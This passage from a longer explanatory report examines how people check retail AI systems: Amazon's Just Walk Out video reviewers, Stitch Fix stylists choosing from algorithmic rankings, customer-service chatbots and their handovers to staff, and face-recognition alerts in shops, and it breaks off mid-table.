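The review rate can stay high even when the software learns, partly because shops change their layouts and products, and each change can create difficult cases. An Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that planned changes to the Fresh shops would have required significant retraining of Just Walk Out. The company gave this as one reason for replacing it there with Dash Carts, shopping trolleys that identify goods and show a running total. Kumar also said that people doing a big grocery shop want to see what they are spending. Retail Insight Network instead attributes the switch to labelling that took too much work without improving the software enough. Amazon disputes the review figures behind that account. A Dash Cart also costs less than covering a large shop with cameras, so the company could have switched for several reasons.

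A lower review rate would not prove that the software had improved either, because Amazon, like Presto, could reduce reviews by lowering the confidence threshold. To show improvement, Amazon would also need to publish the error rate, measured on a random sample of receipts and separately for small and large shops.

### The people who watch the clips

The best evidence on working conditions comes from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The eyes of Amazon* (2022). The Bureau interviewed 33 current and former Amazon employees, 21 of whom reviewed videos. Most of the article is about reviewers who checked footage from Amazon's warehouses, where workers place goods on shelves. The article identifies only one of the people it quotes, whom it calls Ishan, as a member of the Amazon Go team, which reviewed footage from shops.

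Ishan said that he regularly had headaches and got only four minutes a day to use the bathroom outside his scheduled breaks. He said the pay was very low and the workload stressful and never-ending. Amazon replied that employees are free to use the bathroom as needed and that the accounts do not represent the vast majority of the team. One worker's account cannot show how common these conditions were among shop reviewers.

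Some warehouse reviewers watched as many as 8,000 videos a day, and several reported eye pain or headaches. An on-screen timer measured how long they spent on each clip, and slow workers risked retraining or losing their jobs. They had to meet accuracy targets of between 95 and 99.5 percent. In a ranking of 25 employees in India, the fastest averaged 5.7 seconds per video and the slowest 13. The Indian interviewees earned an average of 25,000 rupees a month, then about £265, but the Bureau does not give separate figures for the warehouse and shop teams.

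Shop reviewers may not have worked at the same speed, since deciding whether a box landed on a shelf may take less time than working out which of three shoppers took a yogurt. But the same pressure would affect the quality of either job. In the formula, faster work lowers the cost of a review, *k*, but tired or hurried workers also lower the share of errors fixed, *r*. A manager who tracks only the seconds per clip will miss the extra mistakes.

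Some reviewers in India and Costa Rica told the Bureau that they did not know how Amazon used their work. Like the tutors in Faas and colleagues' study, they had little way of knowing whether their corrections made a difference.

### Just Walk Out after Amazon's own shops

In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops. Most were due to shut by 1 February, but those in California would stay open longer to meet state requirements, according to VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail*. Amazon said it had not found "the right economic model" for a large expansion. Fortune (2026) reported that some of the 16,000 corporate job cuts announced the next day were related to the closures. Neither account mentions human reviewers, so the closures are weak evidence about whether Just Walk Out needed too many of them.

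Amazon reported in January 2026 that more than 360 locations run by other businesses used Just Walk Out, including over 150 that opened in 2025. It has also installed the system in more than 40 shops for workers at its own fulfilment centres. VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) reports that a shop with Just Walk Out opened at a college in Washington state in September 2026.

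Amazon appears to have published no review rate for any of these shops, and there seems to be no independent figure newer than the disputed one from 2022. The company did report 17.7 million shopping visits and 36.7 million items over a year, or about two items per visit. With baskets that small, the review rate would probably be well below that of a grocery shop, even if the software had not improved since 2022. Reviewers could still have a lot of work, since one review for every 50 visits would come to 354,000 reviews a year.

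Amazon uses a different version of Just Walk Out for clothes and other soft goods, which cameras struggle to track. Customers carry tagged goods through a lane that reads the tags by radio. Until recently they saw the total only after paying, but the newest lanes show it on a screen beforehand, so a customer who picked up one football shirt and sees a charge for two can object before paying.

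## Stitch Fix: stylists who choose from an algorithm's suggestions

Stitch Fix is an American online styling service, founded in 2011, that posts boxes of clothes, called Fixes, to its clients. Software ranks the stock for each client, a human stylist chooses what goes in the box, and the client keeps what they want and returns the rest. Stitch Fix had about 2.3 million active clients at the end of August 2026, according to Modern Retail's *How Stitch Fix is using AI and customer feedback*.

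Stitch Fix's stylists correct an algorithm's personalised suggestions by judging whether a client will like a particular cardigan, whereas Amazon's reviewers work out what a customer took. Most of the public detail about the stylists' work comes from Stitch Fix's engineers, executives and filings, and the company has an obvious interest in showing that combining stylists with an algorithm works.

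### One box, from profile to returns

A client called Ruth, for example, might ask in January for clothes to wear on a cruise. Stitch Fix's online tour of its algorithms describes what happens to a request like hers. Her profile already contains her sizes, her tastes and any features she wants to avoid. An algorithm assigns her order to a warehouse, weighing its distance from her against how well its stock suits her. Software then rules out anything she has received before or asked not to get.

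Several algorithms score the remaining items. One favours clothes that people with similar tastes have liked. Another uses her purchases and comments to work out whether her "medium" is a small medium or a large one. Others compare the stock with pictures she has saved on Pinterest and with the words of her request. Stitch Fix's annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2025), says the company computes the probability that each client will keep each item.

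Another algorithm matches Ruth with a stylist, based on any history between them and how similar their tastes are. The stylist sees the ranked items beside Ruth's notes and pictures, chooses some and writes a note on how to wear them. *Despite machines taking over the world, humans still prove useful* (Livins and Martin, 2016) describes stylists choosing five items for each box.

The stylist is in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, since nothing ships until she finishes. She also does more than someone who presses "approve", because she puts the box together herself. But she chooses from clothes the algorithms recommend, so if the ideal linen dress is in another warehouse, she will probably never see it.

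Ruth pays a $20 styling fee, which comes off the price of anything she keeps. She returns the rest in a prepaid bag and can comment on the fit, price, style and quality of each item. Stitch Fix says these comments inform both its algorithms and its stylists. On this account, Ruth doesn't approve the box before it ships, but she can reverse any choice in it by posting the item back.

### What the stylist knew and the software did not

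When Stitch Fix designed this arrangement, its software worked mainly with facts that fit into a table, such as colour, size and price. *Machine and Expert-Human Resources* (Colson, 2014) describes how stylists handled the rest. They read request notes, looked at Pinterest boards and videos, and drew on their sense of current trends. They also made the items work together as a set, which is hard to do by scoring each one separately. One of Colson's examples of a request that needed a human reader was about a cruise, like Ruth's. The software ran first because a stylist's time was much more expensive.

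The division of work between stylists and software shifted well before chatbots became common. In the online tour, image software already scores Pinterest pictures and language software scores request notes. Stitch Fix's *Your Opinion Matters* (2022) later described training GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to turn clients' written comments into lists of features such as "soft" or "stretchy". Stylists wrote about 10,000 labelled examples to train it, which let the software take over part of their reading.

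Newer models help stylists with their own tasks. Jeff Cooper, a data science director at Stitch Fix, said generative AI had saved close to 20 percent of the time stylists spent writing notes to clients (interview extract in State of AI, 2024). Stitch Fix has also said that GPT-4 can help stylists review a client's old request notes, since a loyal client may have written more than a hundred. In 2025 the company introduced an AI Style Assistant that talks with clients and shows them generated outfits to help them explain what they want (Stitch Fix, 2025). The assistant turns the result into a visual request for the stylist, according to eTail's *Technology as an Engine for Human Connection*.

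By 2026, software could do part of almost every task that Colson had reserved for people. INFORMS (2022), a professional society for operations research, published an account of how Stitch Fix combined machine learning with its stylists' expertise to recommend outfits and even fill a whole box. Stylists still make the final choice, and a newer service, Stylist Connect, lets them communicate with clients almost in real time.

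This saves work, but it may also make the stylist less able to catch the software's mistakes. In 2014 she could catch them partly because she had information the software lacked. Suppose Ruth wrote three years ago that wool makes her itch, and an AI summary of her old notes leaves this out. If the ranking doesn't account for it either, the stylist no longer has a reason to reject a wool jumper.

A stylist without the summary might have missed the comment too. Cooper spoke of a couple of hundred thousand boxes a week and a couple of thousand stylists, or roughly 100 boxes per stylist each week. With that workload, few people would read a hundred old notes before choosing a jumper. The safest design would probably keep the original notes one click away and show which notes each line of the summary came from.

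### Why shorts score well in winter

Stitch Fix's *Simulacra And Selection* (2019) explains that the company's ranking model estimates the chance that a client will like an item *if a stylist decides to send it*. The company cannot observe whether clients would have liked the items that stylists left out. One odd result is that the model tends to score shorts highly in the middle of winter.

The likely reason is that stylists send shorts in January only to people like Ruth. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clients have mentioned a holiday somewhere warm. Stylists send shorts to those 100, and 80 keep them. In the company's data, clients now keep shorts 80 percent of the time. If only 10 percent of the other 900 would have kept them, the true figure for all 1,000 clients is 17 percent.

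The high score does little harm while a stylist makes the final choice, because she won't send shorts to a client in snowy weather with no holiday planned. It becomes dangerous if a manager sees the 80 percent and concludes that the software can fill boxes alone, since that success depended on the stylist's judgement. Giving the model the request notes would help only partly, because it would still have no examples of clients without a holiday who received shorts.

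Stitch Fix's other service, Freestyle, shows recommendations directly to clients, who buy whatever they like. The company needed a new way to tell whether these recommendations were good, because no stylist judged them first (Gardiol, 2022, *Experts in-the-Loop at Stitch Fix*).

### The jumper that nobody sends

A good item can also stay at the bottom of the ranking because nobody has tried it. In an invented example, 50 percent of a shop's clients would keep a blue jumper and 70 percent would keep a red one. The red jumper comes from a new brand, so the model starts with a low estimate for it and always recommends the blue one.

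| | Clients who would keep it | Model's first estimate | Times sent in 1,000 boxes | Model's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jumper | 70 fewer per 350 than the red, or 50% | 50% | 1,000 | About 50% |
| Red jumper | 70% | 40% | 0 | 40% |

More sales of the blue jumper only make the model's predictions about it more certain. A stylist can break this pattern if she notices the red jumper, but she won't see it if the model ranks it too low. An item produces evidence only if the model shows it to a stylist and she chooses it. If the model shows the red jumper to stylists for one client in ten, and they choose it one time in ten, only one client in a hundred receives it.

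A small random trial would fix this. If the shop sends the red jumper to 50 clients chosen at random, about 35 should keep it. With a sample that small, the true rate would probably lie between 57 and 83 percent, still above the blue jumper's 50 percent. Switching to the red jumper would then add about 200 sales per 1,000 boxes. If the model's guess of 40 percent had been right, the shop would have lost about five sales in the trial.

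Random trials can also correct the score for shorts. Suppose the shop gives each of the 900 clients without a holiday a 1 in 30 chance of receiving a pair. About 30 people get them and 3 keep them. Each of those 3 stands for 30 similar clients, while each holidaymaker stands only for herself, because all of them received shorts:

**(80 × 1 + 3 × 30) ÷ 1,000 = 17 percent**

This recovers the true figure, whereas dividing the 83 pairs kept by the 130 sent would give 64 percent. The method works only if every client has some chance of receiving the item. It also involves sending 27 people shorts they don't want in January, so a company has good reason to look for cheaper evidence.

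One source is Style Shuffle, a feature where clients see one product at a time and vote on it. Fortune reported that the feature had collected some 3 billion ratings. Voting requires no postage and can cover clothes that no stylist has sent, but Ruth cannot tell from a photograph whether the sleeves are too short.

Another approach is a "multi-armed bandit", which tries uncertain options at first and shifts towards the best one as results come in. In dbt Labs' *Ep 3*, Brian Amadio, a data scientist at Stitch Fix, explained how the company uses bandits. Stylists can also add variety by including an occasional surprise, but they will usually send it to someone they expect to like it, which brings back the problem with the shorts.

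Trials are harder to run when the groups share stock. If one group's stylists send out all the best coats, the other group gets worse boxes, whichever method is better. Stitch Fix deals with this by dividing its stock between the groups on paper, in what it calls a virtual warehouse.

### Rejections, returns and ratings

Stylists and clients correct the software in different ways, and each correction leaves something out.

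| Correction | What it reveals | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A stylist leaves out a recommended item | She preferred other items for this client and this box | Whether the client would have liked it |
| A client returns an item | She did not want it at that price once she had tried it | Whether the problem was taste, fit, money or something she already owned |
| A client rates an item | Her stated opinion, even of something she never received | How it would fit, if she saw only a picture |

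Little is lost when a stylist rejects a suggestion, because nothing has shipped yet. But she may reject a good blouse only because she has already picked a similar one, and a model trained to treat that rejection as dislike would learn something false. Stitch Fix tests different versions of the stylists' screen to learn how they decide, and says that this improves its algorithms. It does not appear to have explained publicly whether individual rejections become training data.

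Returns are more useful when clients give a reason. If Ruth returns trousers because they are too long, the software should change its estimate of her size but not its estimate of her taste. Retail Brew's *How Stitch Fix uses AI to take personalization to the next level* (2023) describes how the company converts such comments into numbers that its recommendation model can use.

Keeping an item is an imperfect sign of satisfaction, partly because Stitch Fix discounts the whole order if clients keep a certain number of items. Suppose a box holds five items at $50 each, with a 25 percent discount for keeping them all, and Ruth likes four. After the credit for her styling fee, she pays $180 if she returns the fifth item and $167.50 if she keeps it. She saves $12.50 by keeping a top she will never wear, and the sales data record all five items as successes.

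The styling fee has a similar effect. A client who dislikes the whole box loses her $20 fee if she returns everything, so keeping a $25 scarf costs her only $5 more. Another client may love a coat but return it because she can't afford it. A model that predicts what people keep will therefore reflect prices and discounts as well as taste. State of AI's account of the interview lists defining client satisfaction as one of the company's challenges. Asking clients a month later whether they had worn each item would give a better measure, though many would not answer.

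A stylist can't choose a dress with pockets if the warehouse has none, so some feedback calls for different stock. Modern Retail reports that in August 2026 Stitch Fix launched a small collection for teachers, drawing on more than 5,000 notes from clients who teach. More than half had asked for practical features such as stretch, coverage or pockets.

### Whether stylists improve the boxes

Stitch Fix has long claimed that stylists and software do better together than alone. Livins and Martin express this as *h + m + hm*, where *h* is the human's contribution, *m* is the machine's and *hm* is the extra benefit of combining them. They give no figures for these terms. Researchers have run field experiments on merchants who override algorithms, but there appears to be no public controlled comparison of Stitch Fix boxes with and without a stylist.

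Stitch Fix could run an experiment in which it randomly gives some clients a box filled by the software and others a box chosen by a stylist. Both groups would get the same kind of note and a fair share of the stock. Comparing Fix clients with Freestyle clients would not be a fair test, because people choose between the services themselves, and those who want help may differ from those who like to browse.

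The best published figures are about the stylists who train and check the software for Freestyle. Gardiol describes stylists checking a random sample of each day's computer-generated outfits against agreed criteria. Because the sample is random, they can also catch mistakes the software made with high confidence. Developers also used the stylists' verdicts to build a model that predicts which outfits have a problem before clients see them.

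Stylists then created their own outfits, which developers used as training data. Gardiol reports that this raised revenue by an unstated amount and raised the company's internal quality measure by 14 percent. The revenue result is more persuasive, even without a number, because the quality measure was based on the stylists' own checks. Software that learned to imitate stylists would probably score better on it whether or not clients liked the outfits more.

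Stitch Fix's recent sales cannot settle the question either. Revenue rose 6.4 percent to $1.3 billion in the 2026 financial year (Howland, *Stitch Fix keeps sales expectations in check as it loses active clients*, 2026). In the final quarter, revenue per active client rose 7.8 percent while the number of active clients fell 1.4 percent (etailment, *Stitch Fix*, 2026). Average spending can rise simply because the clients who bought least have left. The chief executive, Matt Baer, also attributes higher Freestyle spending to a tool that generates pictures of clients wearing recommended outfits, but clients who upload a selfie to try it may already have been keener to buy.

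### Fewer stylists, with more AI

Stitch Fix had more than 500 stylists in 2014, by Colson's count. The number later passed 2,000, according to his interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, and Fortune put it at about 3,000. In August 2025 it was 1,710, according to the company's annual report.

Stitch Fix may have fewer stylists partly because it has fewer clients. Gardiol mentions around 4 million clients in 2022 and 2.3 million in 2025, a fall of about two-fifths that would reduce the need for stylists even if the software had not changed. To separate this effect from that of AI, one would need to know how many boxes each stylist fills and how long each box takes.

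Noah Zamansky, a vice president at Stitch Fix, told a trade conference in 2026 that the more the company invests in AI, the more it invests in its stylists, according to ClickZ's *Why Stitch Fix Is Doubling Down on Human Stylists*. The company says AI helps stylists choose products, which leaves them more time for clients. It could equally use the time saved to give each stylist more boxes to fill, and it has not published figures that would show which has happened.

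## Customer-service assistants that hand over to a person

Stitch Fix's stylists finish their work before the client sees any of it, but in customer service an AI assistant usually answers first and a person steps in only if something triggers a handover. By then the customer may have spent ten minutes explaining the problem and already acted on a wrong answer.

### One return, step by step

Suppose Amir orders a €90 coffee grinder and the courier loses it for three weeks. By the time he decides to return it, the shop's 30-day return period, which runs from the order date, has just ended. He opens the chat on the shop's website, where the assistant looks up his order and tells him he is too late.

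Assistants commonly hand a chat over when the customer asks for a person or when the software is unsure what the customer wants. They also do so when the customer mentions a subject that the shop always reserves for staff, such as fraud or an injury, or when the assistant has failed several times in a row. In Amir's case, the assistant has understood the question and correctly applied the rule, so the chat could end without a handover unless he asks for one.

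Products differ in what they pass to the person who takes over. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) compares three. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation and relevant stored details, Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread, and a business using Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. The documentation for these products describes no check that the person has understood the case. A summary such as "customer wants to return grinder after 35 days" can be accurate but leave out a lost parcel that is the only reason to make an exception.

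The person who takes over also needs the authority to make an exception. A shop might let the assistant refund up to €20, an agent up to €100 and a supervisor anything above that. If the agent can only repeat the 30-day rule the assistant gave, the handover doesn't help the customer.

A refund from the agent helps the next customer only if the shop also records the reason and starts counting the 30 days from delivery.

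### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. According to Klarna's press release, which FF News republished as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries, and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Fortune (2024) reported that the company expected profit to improve by $40 million.

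All of these are Klarna's own figures. OpenAI repeats several of them on its website, but it supplied the technology, so it is hardly an independent source. There appears to be no outside audit.

Klarna's figure of 700 agents is hard to interpret. At 11 minutes each, the 2.3 million conversations would have taken agents about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for some 2,600 people. The lower figure makes sense if agents handled nearly four chats at once, if the 11 minutes included waiting, or if many of the chats were too simple to take that long. Any of these is plausible, but the last would weaken the comparison between the assistant's 2 minutes and the agents' 11, because the assistant would have been getting easier questions.

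For most of 2024 Klarna presented the assistant as a reason to employ fewer people. In December Fortune reported that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had presented the company's results using an AI-generated version of himself to show that AI could eventually replace all jobs. According to the software vendor Perspective AI's *Klarna AI Customer Service* (2026), he told Bloomberg in May 2025 that Klarna had cut too deeply and was hiring people for premium support again. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a plan for people to provide a "VIP" service while AI answered the easy questions. Klarna would recruit some of these agents from its own customers and let them log in when demand rose.

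Klarna continued to rely on the assistant after this change of direction. Sacra reports that by early 2026 Klarna said the assistant did the work of more than 850 agents. *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* (Miller, 2026) gives figures of about 800 agents and 1.3 million inquiries a month, without a clear date for either. That would be roughly 1,600 inquiries per agent a month, about half the 3,300 implied by the first month's figures. The inquiries may have become harder, or Klarna may have changed how it counts, so a rise from the work of 700 agents to that of 850 doesn't by itself show that the assistant is solving more problems.

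Klarna does not appear to have published how often its assistant hands customers over to a person, or how many customers ask for a person and do not reach one.

### When few customers reach a person

A low handover rate can mean that the assistant solves most problems, or that customers give up because they can't find how to reach a person. The invented figures below are for two shops whose assistants each hold 1,000 chats and hand over 100.

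| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Chats that end without a person | 900 | 900 |
| Problem solved by the assistant | 810 | 450 |
| Problem not solved | 90 | 450 |
| Customer returns with the same problem within a week | 60 | 250 |
| Customer asks for a person and never reaches one | 10 | 200 |

Both shops can report that AI handled 90 percent of chats, but the last two rows show how they differ. The figures in those rows are fairly easy to collect. The shop has to count returns by phone and email as well as chat, or a customer who gives up on the assistant and rings instead will be counted as a success. It should also compare the result with what human agents achieve, since customers often come back whoever answers. On Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, 43 percent of the chats in one large trial led to another contact about the same problem within seven days.

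Some customers never return because they have given up on getting their money back. To find them, the shop could read a random sample of chats that ended without a handover and check the orders to see whether any promised refund was paid. Satisfaction scores are a weaker guide because only 17 percent of customers in the Taobao trial left a rating, and someone who left the chat angry may not bother to.

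### When handovers work

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on what happens after a handover. The trial covered 647 Taobao service workers and about 681,000 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent, which handled standard problems, and to keep answering other customers themselves. The remaining workers answered all their customers without the agent.

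The supervising workers were on the loop. One algorithm alerted them when a request went beyond what the AI could do, and another alerted them when the customer seemed frustrated. Once a worker took over a chat, they finished it.

Standard problems took less time with the AI, but customers rated those chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts showed no clear change in the main analysis, but rose by 2.5 percentage points in a finer analysis by the hour. Ratings for the other chats rose slightly, apparently because the workers could give those customers more attention.

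Wang and colleagues then matched 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar ones handled entirely by people.

| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handover | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Alert about a request beyond the AI | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker took over without an alert | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
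| Alert about frustration | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |

(Wang and colleagues report the changes in length as differences in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages.)

Customers handed over for technical reasons lost some time but were as satisfied as if a person had answered from the start. Handovers after an alert that the customer was frustrated went badly. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to timing, because those alerts tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already angry. They argue that workers then see little hope of rescuing the conversation and try less hard.

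Timing probably matters, but this comparison may exaggerate its effect. The workers were assigned at random, but the type of handover depended on how the chat went. Wang and colleagues matched chats partly on the tone of the customer's first message, which cannot identify everyone who will become angry later. The frustrated group therefore contains only customers who became upset, some of whom would have become angry with a human agent too, while the matched group includes many who stayed calm.

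The evidence of reduced effort is also modest. After an alert about frustration, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 after other handovers, and took about one second longer to reply than after a technical alert. They showed as much empathy as in other chats but offered somewhat poorer solutions. Pay may have contributed, since workers earned a quality bonus on other chats but apparently not on the standard problems the AI could handle.

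In a better test, Alibaba would send the alert after the first sign of annoyance in a randomly chosen half of chats and at the usual point in the rest. If earlier alerts improved the outcome, other shops would have good reason to use them, even though their handover rates would rise.

In chats without a handover, customers came back no more often than those served by people, so the AI seems to have solved about as many problems, and in half the time. But customers rated the AI almost a full point lower than they rated people, so relying on a single measure could mislead.

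### A wrong answer that nobody checked

A handover can't help a customer who doesn't know that anything is wrong. Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot wrote that a customer who had already travelled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, which ruled out such claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36, applied for the reduction within a week, and was refused.

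An Air Canada employee had a chance to catch the chatbot's mistake when Moffatt rang the same day to ask about the size of the discount. The employee said that each flight would cost about C$380, but there is no evidence that they discussed when to apply. In February 2023, when Moffatt still had no refund, another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

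In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be held liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on it. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

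The tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia, and Business Law Today points out that its ruling was not a court decision. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), calls the ruling an incremental development of existing law on automated tools. The kind of software involved is unknown because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. The ruling is still a clear warning to shops, because the business had to pay for a mistake that none of its staff had seen.

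A confidence threshold would have missed this answer if the chatbot was overconfident. A shop could instead have the assistant quote its refund policy word for word, or hold any promise of money until an employee approves it. The second option adds human oversight, but it makes those customers wait.

### AI that drafts and a person who sends

In another arrangement, the AI suggests each reply and a human agent decides whether to send it, so a wrong draft reaches the customer only if the agent approves it. With a handover, the customer has already received the assistant's earlier replies by the time a person takes over.

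The best-known study of AI-drafted replies in customer service is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). It followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who helped small American businesses use a large company's accounting-style office software. A tool based on an early GPT model suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Customers never saw the suggestions, and agents could edit or ignore them.

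The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had few trainers and a limited budget. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare how each agent's work changed after getting the tool with the work of agents who did not yet have it. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because managers chose who went first. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 chats an hour and those who never got it resolved 1.7, but comparing only these figures would have been misleading because the first group was already resolving 2.0 before it got the tool.

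After allowing for such differences, the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. The gain was about 30 percent for less skilled and newer agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

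The tool was trained partly on the best agents' past conversations, which helps to explain why it was more useful to the others. Newer agents seemed to learn from it, because they still worked faster than before when a fault switched the suggestions off. Top agents also began to follow the suggestions more often, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that this will leave fewer original answers for training later versions.

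*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on Taobao in which Alibaba gave AI-written drafts to about half of 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience. The drafts covered only the start of a chat, when the agent works out the problem and proposes a solution. Agents used them in about one chat in five, and sent them unchanged about three times as often as they edited them.

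Access to AI drafts raised ratings by 0.8 points for agents who had previously scored in the bottom fifth, and lowered them by 0.3 points for those in the top fifth. The best agents used the drafts least, so blind trust in the AI probably doesn't explain their lower ratings. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. When they used it, they spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly. A manager could reasonably give the drafts to new staff and let the strongest agents choose whether to use them.

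Across all agents, the drafts made chats slightly faster and better rated but did not reduce repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues' explanation is that the agents' authority had not changed. A draft can help an agent find the right rule and explain it kindly, but Amir still needs someone who can waive the 30 days. Neither Taobao trial found the 25 percent fall in repeat contacts that Klarna claims. The systems differ, so this doesn't refute Klarna's figure, but the figure would be more convincing if it came from a similar trial.

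### What tau-bench measures

Developers often test service agents on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks first published in 2024. *CAST* (2026) describes the retail part, which has 500 invented customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks such as returns, exchanges and changes of address. A language model plays the customer. The agent being tested talks to it, follows the shop's written policy, and uses 15 tools to look up or change orders.

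*Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that, in grading, the agent passes if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer what the task required. An agent that politely promises a refund but never issues it therefore fails, though a real customer might rate it highly.

Scores have risen quickly. In the original 2024 tests, the best models completed fewer than half the tasks overall. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its own model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 92 percent on the retail tasks of the successor, tau2-bench. Newer models have since appeared.

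An average of 92 percent also does not show how consistent the agent is. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the share of tasks an agent completes in all *k* attempts. An agent with the same 92 percent chance of success on every task will complete only about half of them in all eight of eight attempts (0.92⁸ ≈ 0.51). An agent that always fails the same 8 percent of tasks and always completes the others will still score 92 percent. The second agent is much easier to supervise, because the shop can find out which requests it fails and send those to a person.

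The test has faults. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, warns that some tasks still have no valid solution or more than one, and that the way tau-bench combines scores makes some models look better than they are. *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real ones, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines the same problem by having people play the customer in 165 of the tasks. An extension called tau-trait gives the simulated customers more varied personalities. On Taobao, handovers went worst when the customer had lost patience, so an agent's score with a cooperative simulated customer is a poor guide to how often a person will need to take over.

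### The right to reach a person

Two recent European laws limit how far a business can rely on its assistant. Spain's customer-service law, Law 10/2025, took effect at the end of December 2025 and gave companies twelve months to adapt. It covers basic services such as energy, water, transport and telecoms, and large companies in other sectors, broadly those with at least 250 workers or more than €50 million in annual turnover. It would apply to a national supermarket chain but not to an independent coffee kiosk.

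Companies covered by the law cannot make an automated system the only way to get help, and must let customers ask for a person. The law also sets a standard that 95 percent of calls should be answered within three minutes. Without this standard, a company could offer a human agent in theory but leave callers on hold until they gave up.

EU Directive 2023/2673 gives customers a right to deal with a person when they buy financial services at a distance, such as a loan or an insurance policy bought online. The right does not cover ordinary shopping. If the seller uses a chatbot or another online tool to explain the product, the customer can ask for a person before signing, and in justified cases afterwards. The person must use the same language as the information given before the contract. Member states had to apply these rules from 19 June 2026. The directive also requires an online button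 for withdrawing from a contract, and that requirement does apply to ordinary online shops.

The directive is more relevant to Klarna than to most shops because Klarna sells credit, though the EU's separate consumer credit rules may take precedence for some of its products. Data-protection law gives people other rights when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them.

Neither law guarantees that the person can do more than the assistant. Under the Spanish law, Amir could insist on speaking to a person at a large retailer and be connected within three minutes to an agent who cannot extend the return period.

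## Face recognition in shops: staff who check an alert before acting

Some shops use face recognition to spot people whom staff have previously caught stealing or threatening someone. The software compares everyone who walks in with a list of photographs and alerts staff when it finds a likely match. This is an unwelcome form of personalisation, because staff decide whether a customer may stay based on who they think she is. A wrong match can do more harm than a wrong answer about a refund, because a guard may accuse the customer of theft in front of her children.

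The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the New Zealand supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island both relied on staff to catch wrong matches. Their results differed widely, and much of the difference arose before any employee looked at an alert.

### From the camera to the conversation

Suppose a man threatens a cashier in a supermarket. Staff add a picture of him from the security video to the watchlist, the shop's list of photographs. The software turns his face into a template, a set of numbers that describes it. Two weeks later Daniel, who has never been in trouble, comes in for bread. The software makes a template of his face from a camera image and scores its similarity to each template from the watchlist. If a score reaches the threshold, staff receive an alert, check the match and decide whether to approach him.

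Staff check only the people the software flags. If it misses the man who made the threat, they get no alert to check.

The similarity score is easy to misread. A score of 93 percent measures how alike two faces are on the supplier's own scale. It does not mean there is a 93 percent chance that Daniel is the man in the photograph, because that chance also depends on how many of the shop's visitors are on the list.

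Comparing two pictures of a stranger is also harder than it sounds. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* explains that people find the task trivial with familiar faces because they know how those faces vary from photo to photo, knowledge they lack for a stranger. A guard who has dealt with the man in person therefore has an advantage over a new guard who has never met him.

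### Why false alerts can outnumber true ones

Suppose 100,000 people visit a shop and 20 of them are on its watchlist. The software detects 90 percent of those 20, which gives 18 true alerts. It also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 99,980, which gives about 100 false ones. About 85 percent of the alerts therefore point to the wrong person, despite the low error rate, because shoppers who are not on the watchlist far outnumber those who are.

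Now suppose an employee checks each alert, dismisses 90 percent of the false ones and keeps 95 percent of the true ones. About 17 true alerts and 10 false ones remain. More than a third of the people staff approach have done nothing wrong, even though the employee judged about nine in ten alerts correctly.

A second employee can help a great deal or not at all, depending on how the two work together. In the table, staff approach a shopper only if everyone who checks the alert confirms it.

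| Who checks the alert | Listed people approached | Wrong people approached | Share of approaches that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 100 | 85% |
| One employee | 17 | 10 | 37% |
| Two, but the second always agrees with the first | 17 | 10 | 37% |
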